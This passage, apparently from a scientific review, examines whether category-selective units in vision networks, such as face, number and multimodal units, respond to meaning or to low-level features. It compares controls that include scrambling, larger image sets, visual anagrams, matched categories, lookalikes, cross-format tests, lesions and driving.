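The two studies also report opposite effects of training on the number of selective units. Prince and colleagues found more than twice as many after training, while Baek and colleagues found that networks trained on pictures that included faces had fewer face units than untrained ones. Training on ordinary ImageNet also lowered the units' average selectivity, while adding a separate class of faces to the training raised it. Baek and colleagues suggest that such training sharpens the strongly tuned units and prunes the weak ones. The two results could both be right, because Baek and colleagues counted face units in the last convolutional layer and Prince and colleagues counted units for four categories in fc6. Even so, the number of selective units is an unreliable measure of what a network has learned.

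Later work gives more reason to doubt these counts. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, applied four common measures of face selectivity to VGG-16, a 16-layer network that had learned to recognise both faces and objects. Up to 20% of the units in a layer counted as face-selective under a ratio of average responses, but never more than 3% did under any of the other three measures, including the test that Baek and colleagues used. They also compared trained and untrained versions of the network. From the middle layers onwards, the measures agreed less in the untrained version about which units were the most selective, and their agreement grew with depth only in the trained version. One would expect this if the selectivity found in untrained units depends partly on the test used to find it.

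A public reviewer of *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, a study of a network trained without faces, objected to classifying units as either selective or not, noting that neuroscientists usually treat selectivity as a matter of degree. The reviewer was also concerned that the study's images of faces and other objects came from different collections and differed in resolution, background and contrast.

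The broadest survey so far supports Prince and colleagues' result. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, used a standard human localizer to look for category-selective units in 35 models. They found "robust" category-selective units in all of the pretrained models and none of the untrained ones. Prince and colleagues' result is therefore unlikely to be specific to AlexNet. Untrained networks could still contain weakly selective units, however, because a unit can pass a significance test without being robust.

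### More pictures of the same kind

A different check is to add more pictures of the same kind, as was done in a dispute about "number units". Nasr and colleagues had reported that 9.6% of the units in the last convolutional layer of an object-recognition network were selective for the number of dots in a picture. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the test on the same network with random weights and found a higher share, 12.8%. When they raised the number of pictures from 336 to 960, the share in the trained network fell to about 2%, and with 3,840 pictures it fell to zero. The share in the untrained network also fell rapidly.

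Zhang and Wu attribute the passing units to the small number of pictures in the original test, compared with the 37,632 units in the layer. That can't be the whole explanation, because noise alone would have made only about 1% of units pass at the threshold used (p < 0.01). A unit passed if it responded differently to different numbers of dots and, unusually, showed *no* significant effect of which of three sets the dots came from. The sets differed in features such as dot size and spacing. More pictures make small effects easier to detect, so a unit with even a slight sensitivity to dot size will eventually fail as pictures are added. The units probably did respond reliably to something that varied with number, but it was not number alone.

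Face units do not have to meet any such requirement, so more pictures of the same kind only help weak preferences reach significance. Making fLoc ten times larger would therefore not remove the units Baek and colleagues found, and would probably add more. Only different kinds of pictures can show that these units do not respond to faces as a category.

### How much of the argument is left

Units in random networks pass scrambled controls, including matched ones, in numbers far above chance, so passing does not establish that a unit has learned a category. This holds even though such units are fewer, weaker and less general than those in trained networks, because those differences showed up in the t values and the second image set, not in the scrambled-image tests.

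The replies limit what results from untrained networks imply about trained ones. A preference for faces in an untrained unit is no evidence that trained face units work the same way, and the second image set is good evidence that many of them do not. On Prince and colleagues' figures, a unit in the trained fc6 was about 2.4 times as likely to pass as one in the untrained fc6 (35.7/14.6), so passing is weak evidence that learning produced the preference. An experimenter can get a similar figure for any other network by running the same localizer on several copies with random weights. For Lu and Wang's counts, the right baseline would be a ResNet-50 with random weights, shown the same images.

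A unit can generalise to a second set of images without responding to meaning. Testing on a second set makes an accidental match with one set's layout unlikely, but a unit that has learned to detect roundness would still pass, because the new faces are round too.

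## Tests that go further than scrambling

Pictures of round things that are not faces can reveal whether a unit responds only to roundness. Janini and Cichy (2026) assembled a large set of such pictures for *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*. They showed the pictures to networks and to people in an fMRI scanner, so they could also check whether face units in networks behave like the FFA.

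### Forty kinds of picture

Janini and Cichy used eight self-supervised ResNet-50 networks, which were trained without labels, like Prince and colleagues' AlexNet. They classified a unit as a face unit if it responded significantly more to faces than to either objects or scenes. They used 150 pictures of each category and no scrambled pictures to select the units.

The researchers then tested the units on two other image sets, fLoc and the colour set that Prince and colleagues had used. In the last stage of every network, the face units as a group still responded more to faces than to bodies, objects, scenes and symbols. In earlier stages, this preference did not carry over to the new sets. It also did not carry over in a ResNet-50 with random weights, even though some of that network's units had passed the first test, so the result for untrained AlexNets holds for a deeper network too.

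The main experiment used 5,152 pictures of 40 kinds, including bubbles, round chairs, empty rooms, cartoon faces and texforms. For each kind, the researchers averaged the responses of the face units and of the FFA in 32 people. Across the 40 averages, the face units correlated with the FFA at 0.73 and the scene units with the PPA at 0.93. Without the preferred category, the correlations were still 0.59 and 0.83, so the match does not come only from a high response to faces or scenes.

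| Comparison | FFA | Face units in the eight networks |
|---|---|---|
| Curved textures against straight-edged ones | Prefers curved | Prefer curved in all eight |
| Animal texforms against texforms of big objects | Prefers animals | Prefer animals |
| Animal faces against ordinary objects | Prefers faces | Prefer faces |
| Objects with illusory faces against matched objects | Prefers illusory faces | Prefer illusory faces |
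| Cartoon faces against ordinary objects | Prefers faces | Prefer faces in one, objects in four |
| Eyes alone against ordinary objects | Prefers eyes | Prefer eyes in four, objects in three |

The most important result here is the units' preference for curved textures. They had preferred faces across three sets of photographs, but they also responded more to bubbles than to metal gratings. Curvature probably contributes to their response to faces, as it seems to in the FFA, though it may not explain all of it. The texform results support the same conclusion, because people could not name the animals in the texforms.

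One of the texform results is weaker than it looks. The face units also preferred animal texforms to texforms of *small* objects, with p = 0.0004. The researchers tested each of the eight networks separately, then calculated how likely it was that so many would show a significant difference by chance. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the probability of four or more doing so is 0.0004. Their printed formula gives this value when three networks show the effect, and the more usual formula gives it when four do, so the effect was significant in only three or four of the eight networks.

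The failure with cartoon faces suggests that the units depend on the surface of a face as well as its shape. But the cartoons were black line drawings on grey, while the objects were photographs. Many units may respond less to any line drawing, just as many may respond less to scrambled images. Comparing cartoon faces with cartoon objects would distinguish between the two explanations.

The results on layout were clearer for scene units. They responded more to an empty room than to the same walls, floor and ceiling rearranged into an impossible space, which local surfaces alone can't explain. They also responded more to the empty room than to a single piece of furniture. When the room was compared with four pieces of furniture, scene units responded more to the room in three networks and more to the furniture in four, with no significant difference in one. The PPA responded clearly more to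 the room. Janini and Cichy suggest that ImageNet may be the cause, since only 0.2% of the pictures they sampled from it showed an empty room.

### Averages can hide disagreement

The 35-model survey by Dipani and Ratan Murty gave a less favourable result. They compared the category-selective units in each model with nine category-selective regions in eight people, using 515 natural photographs. No model agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. For a region's average responses, the median correlation was 0.71 between people but only 0.56 between models and people. For patterns of activity within a region, the figures were 0.47 and 0.21.

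The models' units differed systematically from the brain regions. The FFA responds about as strongly to animal faces as to human ones, but the models' face units did not. The PPA responds less to a scene when there are people in it, but the models' scene units did not. Clothing has little effect on the extrastriate body area, a region that prefers bodies, but it affected the models' body units more. Perhaps some of these units respond partly to clothes, which usually appear in photographs of bodies.

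These results are compatible with the high correlations that Janini and Cichy found, because those were correlations between averages of about 130 pictures each. Suppose the response to a picture has two parts that vary equally. One part depends on what kind of picture it is, and the model and the brain share it. The other is particular to the picture, and they do not share it. For single pictures, the correlation between model and brain is

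1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5

Averaging 100 pictures of each kind cuts the variance of the unshared part to a hundredth, and the correlation becomes

1 / (1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99

A model can therefore match the brain's average responses almost perfectly and still differ from it in its responses to many individual pictures. Even a perfect match on every picture would not show that the units respond to meaning, because the FFA's response seems to depend partly on curvature and texture.

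### The same pieces in a different order

A visual anagram rearranges the pieces of a picture to show a different object, whereas tile scrambling leaves no particular object. Doshi and colleagues made 72 anagram pairs, covering nine animals, for *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. Both pictures in a pair use the same 16 square pieces in a 4 × 4 grid, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other.

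To make the pairs, the researchers used a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it gradually until the picture fits a written description. At each step, their program does the following:

1. Estimate what noise to remove to make the picture more like a wolf.
2. Shuffle the pieces into the second order, and estimate what noise to remove to make that picture more like an elephant.
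3. Put the second estimate back into the first order, add it to the first estimate, and use the sum to update the picture.

After enough steps, the picture looks like a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other.

The *configural shape score* is the percentage of pairs for which a network names both animals correctly. Random guessing among nine animals would score 1/81, or about 1.2%. A network that relied only on the pieces would score zero, because it would give both pictures in a pair the same label.

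Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models on the anagrams. ResNet-50 scored 17%, DINOv2, a self-supervised network, scored 61%, and SigLIP, which learned from captions, scored 78%. The best models came close to the human score. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict these differences well. A network of nearly the same design as SigLIP, but trained on labels, was slightly better at naming ImageNet photographs (76% against 75%) but scored only 24% on the anagrams. Training on stylised pictures, which raises a network's shape bias a good deal, had little or no effect on the anagram score.

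Rearranging the pieces also changes the patterns where they meet, so a network might recognise the animals from the joins. The researchers checked this with three bag-of-local-features networks, whose units respond to patches at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. They classified 41% to 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly but scored only 1.4% to 5.5% on the anagrams.

That check also addresses a small flaw in the method. The anagrams are 256 pixels wide, but the networks received only the central 224. This cropping removes a strip from each of the 12 border pieces, out of 16 in total. Which part a piece loses depends on its position, so the two cropped pictures in a pair do not contain exactly the same content. The local networks' low scores suggest that this difference provides little information about the category.

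The researchers also traced where responses shift from depending on an image's pieces to depending on the whole. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another network trained with captions, two pictures made of the same pieces produced similar responses even when they showed different animals. From just beyond the middle of the network, responses to two pictures of the same animal became more alike, and by the last layers it no longer mattered whether the pieces were the same. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same pieces produced the most similar responses all the way to the final layer.

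These scores are for whole networks, but the same pictures would also work for testing single units. If a unit responds strongly to the wolf and weakly to the elephant made from the same pieces, local features and texture can't explain the difference. Both pictures show a coherent animal, so the general drop that scrambling causes in almost every unit should largely disappear. A unit that detects a wolf-shaped outline would still pass this test. Because all nine categories are animals, testing a face unit would need new anagrams, perhaps of faces and houses.

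### Matching the categories to each other

Another approach uses intact pictures, chosen so that the two categories look alike. *Roles of Category, Shape, and Spatial Frequency* (He, Hung and Cheung, 2020) did this with 16 animals and 16 tools. Half of each were round and half were elongated, so a curled-up squirrel could be compared with a steering wheel.

To check the match, they calculated *gist statistics* for every picture. They filtered the picture at eight orientations and four spatial frequencies, divided each of the 32 results into a 4 × 4 grid, and recorded the average energy in each cell, which gave 512 numbers per picture. By this measure, two round animals differed about as much as a round animal and a round tool did.

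Twenty people viewed the pictures in a scanner. Regions that preferred animals or tools in a separate localizer showed the same preference for these pictures. A classifier could use the activity patterns to tell animals from tools more accurately than it could tell round from elongated shapes or coarse from fine detail. A second group of 20 people gave the same main results. He and colleagues concluded that how people categorise or interpret a picture probably shapes these responses, in addition to its visual features.

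Unlike scrambling, the experiment rules out overall roundness as the full explanation. But average differences within and across categories can appear to match even when one number clearly separates animals from tools. Suppose the 512 numbers vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and one of them averages 3 higher for animals than for tools. The squared distance between two animals then averages 2 × 512 = 1,024, and between an animal and a tool it averages 1,024 + 9 = 1,033. He and colleagues compared 56 pairs within categories with 64 pairs across them for each shape. With that many pairs, a gap of 9 gives a t of only about 0.8, so the test would usually miss it. Yet a unit that responded only to that one number would respond more to a random animal than to a random tool 98% of the time.

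In the actual set, pairs within a category were slightly more alike than pairs across categories in all four comparisons, but none of the differences was significant. The statistics also leave out anything much smaller than a quarter of the picture's width, such as an eye or a patch of fur. A classifier trained on the 512 numbers would be a stricter check, but it could not detect such small features either.

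Verosky and Cheung (2024), in *Characteristics of the emergence of category selectivity in convolutional neural networks*, gave similar-looking pictures of animals and objects to two versions of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and one trained as part of CLIP. Both sorted the pictures with 92% to 98% accuracy. Their early representations grouped the pictures by shape and their late ones by category. Trained networks, like people, can therefore tell animals from objects when overall shape and coarse statistics don't distinguish them.

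When the researchers kept only the coarse detail or only the fine detail, accuracy fell to between 53% and 80%, and the representations grouped pictures by shape in every layer. Filtering doesn't change which animal a picture shows, and people still recognise the animals well. The networks therefore relied on something tied to the normal range of detail in a photograph. This may be fur, which looks quite different without fine detail.

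### Objects that look like something else

A lookalike picture shows an object that resembles one category but belongs to another, such as a mug with the outline and spots of a cow. If a unit responds to the mug as strongly as to a real cow, it is responding to appearance rather than category. If it does not respond, the result is harder to interpret, because the mug may lack the particular animal feature the unit responds to.

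The objects with illusory faces in Janini and Cichy's battery are lookalikes of this kind. The comparison pictures showed the same kinds of object without the illusion, so the unit's preference for the illusory faces must come from their face-like look. This is evidence that the unit doesn't respond only to real faces. But people see a face in such an object too, so the unit could still be responding to what a picture *appears* to show, which some would count as a meaning.

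Lookalikes that people don't mistake for the real category avoid this difficulty. In *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (2024), Lappe and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that synthesised images to excite face cells in monkeys as strongly as possible. The images excited the cells, although people did not rate them as face-like. In another experiment, a model trained only on a cell's responses to pictures without faces could predict the cell's responses to faces.

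Lappe and colleagues extended the idea to neurons that prefer bodies. At each recording site, they measured responses to 475 pictures of a computer-generated monkey in various poses and trained a model to predict them. They used the model to search 6,857 pictures of objects for the ones that should excite the site most, then showed those to the monkeys. Some objects activated the body-selective sites, and the parts responsible tended to resemble parts of a monkey's body. This is a good way to find lookalikes because it selects objects by the site's predicted response rather than the experimenter's judgment of similarity. The same method would work for a unit in a network.

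### Photograph, drawing and written word

Cross-format tests keep the meaning and change the appearance, whereas lookalikes do the reverse. A photograph of a spider, a cartoon spider and the written word "spider" have almost nothing visual in common. If one unit responds to all three, the response is probably not due to texture, roundness or outline.

The idea came from recordings in people with epilepsy. A neuron reported in 2005 responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported similar units in CLIP, which they called "multimodal neurons". The best known responded to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comic drawings, and to pictures of the word "spider". For comparison, they showed a face unit from an older network that had not learned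 from captions, which responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. Many of the face units in Janini and Cichy's networks also failed with cartoons.

A rival explanation for multimodal units is that each one combines several visual detectors. For example, three units in a lower layer might detect a red-and-blue costume with a web pattern, a small body with eight legs, and the letters s-p-i-d-e-r. Each outputs 2 when it finds its feature and 0 otherwise. A unit above them adds the three outputs, subtracts 1, and replaces anything negative with zero. This unit responds only to the costume, the animal and the word, so it passes the cross-format test even though it only checks for three specific visual features.

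CLIP's training would have encouraged it to learn such lists, because it learned to match pictures with captions, and all three kinds of picture come with captions about spiders. OpenAI's announcement of the finding, *Multimodal neurons*, describes the units as extreme examples of "multi-faceted neurons", which respond to several distinct cases. Goh and colleagues warn that the term "concept neurons" could lead people to read too much into the units, and they prefer to compare them to *topics*. Their Donald Trump unit, for example, responded weakly to Mike Pence, and their "morning" unit responded to pictures of breakfast.

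CLIP's mistakes fit this cautious reading. Adding the string "$$$" to a photograph of a dog activated a "finance" unit, and CLIP then classified the dog as a piggy bank. The unit responded to the picture's connection with money but did not distinguish a picture of a piggy bank from one that merely contained a sign for money.

How much the objection matters depends on what "semantic" means. If it requires a response to a person's name as well as their face, these units do better than the FFA. A defender can add that a learned link between an animal, its picture and its name is a large part of what people mean by a concept. A critic can reply that these links may cover only the cases in the training captions, while a person who knows what a spider is can recognise one from a riddle. Testing whether the units can do something similar would require ways of conveying "spider" that CLIP could not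 have learned, and these are hard to find for a network trained on pictures from the internet.

Later studies of CLIP used the *Stroop task*, in which a colour word appears in ink of another colour. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) reports units that respond both to a colour and to its name, some of them in earlier layers of the network. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested whether the word or the ink colour has more influence on CLIP's final output. The researchers compared the output for each of 90 conflicting pictures, such as "RED" in blue ink, with the outputs for the two colour names as bare words, in this case "red" and "blue". The picture's output was closer to that of the written word in 87 cases and to that of the ink colour's name in 3. So even if a unit responds to both a colour and its name when each appears alone,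 the network may not treat them as equal evidence for the same thing.

Newer models that take in both pictures and text allow a stricter test. CLIP's image encoder reads a word from the shapes of its letters, but the newer models receive text directly, so a unit that responds to both a picture and a sentence cannot be relying on a shared visual feature. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found such units, and the pictures and text that each responded to concerned the same concept. It also found units that responded only to pictures or only to text.

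*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) tested the link between words and pictures without using ready-made pictures. For a concept such as Jupiter, the researchers recorded how one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B represents the word. They then adjusted an image until that layer represented it in the same direction, and checked whether a separate model could recognise Jupiter in the result. Across more than 100 concepts, they found that word and picture correspond even in the first layer of the language part of the model. This goes further than showing that one unit responds to two things, because the word alone was enough to produce a recognisable picture. But the correspondence is a property of many units together, so it doesn't show what any one of them responds to. Training could also have produced it by joining separate detectors on a larger scale.

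### Switching units off and on

Causal tests change the units themselves and measure the effect on the network's behavior, whereas all the tests so far measure how a unit responds to a changed picture. In a *lesion* test, the experimenter sets the responses of chosen units to zero.

Prince and colleagues tested the effect of silencing units in their self-supervised AlexNet. They first trained a simple classifier to identify the 1,000 ImageNet categories from the network's late-layer responses, and its top five guesses included the correct category 61.5% of the time. When they set all the face units to zero, accuracy fell by 53 percentage points for the ten most affected categories. Setting the scene units to zero instead raised accuracy for those same categories by about 2 points. Zeroing random groups with the same number of units had no such selective effect.

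The network clearly used its face units, but not necessarily for faces. ImageNet has no face category, and lesioning these units most impaired recognition of several dog breeds and of "seat belt" and "cradle", whose pictures often contain people. Lesioning the *word* units most impaired recognition of insects, along with objects such as padlocks and wallets. Prince and colleagues suggest that this may be because ImageNet contains little text, or because insects and letters both have thin lines. In general, the more strongly a category activated a group of units, the more its recognition suffered when they were removed (the correlation between activation and change in accuracy averaged −0.57). A lesion therefore shows which categories depend on a unit's output, regardless of the unit's label.

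*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) tests causation by both suppressing and driving units. Its model, Topo-Omni, handles pictures, sound and text, and was trained so that units with similar responses lie close together on a simulated sheet of cortex. Suppressing the top 10% of its face units reduced face identification almost to zero but largely spared identification of bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the body, scene or object units left face identification almost intact. Driving the face units made the model report a face for nearly every picture, as described in the opening section. Driving the units for other categories had similar but much weaker effects.

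To drive the units, the researchers showed the model the localizer images and calculated

v = (average response to faces) − (average response to everything else)

for each unit. They then added a multiple of v to the units' responses to a new picture, or subtracted it to suppress them. This means that v contains every difference between the localizer's faces and its other images, including any difference in roundness or smoothness.

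Suppose two units measure roundness and smoothness. Faces average 0.8 and 0.7 on them, and everything else averages 0.3 and 0.2, so v is 0.5 for both. A photograph of a house might give 0.2 and 0.1. Adding v changes these to 0.7 and 0.6, which are close to the values for a face. If the later layers have learned that such values nearly always come from faces, the model will classify the house as a face. Subtracting v from the responses to a real face would make the face hard to identify, for the same reason. Both results would look like those for Topo-Omni, although neither unit responds to anything more abstract than a smooth, round surface.

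AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the face units are necessary and sufficient for the model to perceive faces. Their experiments support this as a claim about how the rest of the model uses the units' output. This is important because a unit could be perfectly selective and still have no effect on anything. But the units could be measuring roundness, which later layers then use as evidence for a face. A doctor uses a thermometer in the same way, as evidence for an infection, although it measures only temperature.

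| Test | What it holds fixed | Explanation it removes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sets of photographs | The category | An accidental match with one set of pictures | Any feature that all the sets have in common, such as roundness |
| Visual anagrams | The local pieces, and the presence of a coherent object | Local features and texture | Outlines and the arrangement of parts |
| Matched categories | Overall shape and coarse image statistics | Roundness, elongation and large differences in spatial frequency | Smaller features, such as eyes or fur |
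| Lookalikes | Much of the appearance, while the category changes | If the unit responds: that it needs a real member of the category | Whether it follows visual features or what the picture seems to show |
| Photograph, drawing and word | The meaning | Any single visual feature | Several detectors that training has joined together |
| Lesions | The picture | That the unit's response has no effect on the network's output | Which property of the picture the unit responds to |
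| Driving | The picture | That the unit's response cannot change the network's answer | Whether later layers are reading a category or a feature that usually comes with it |
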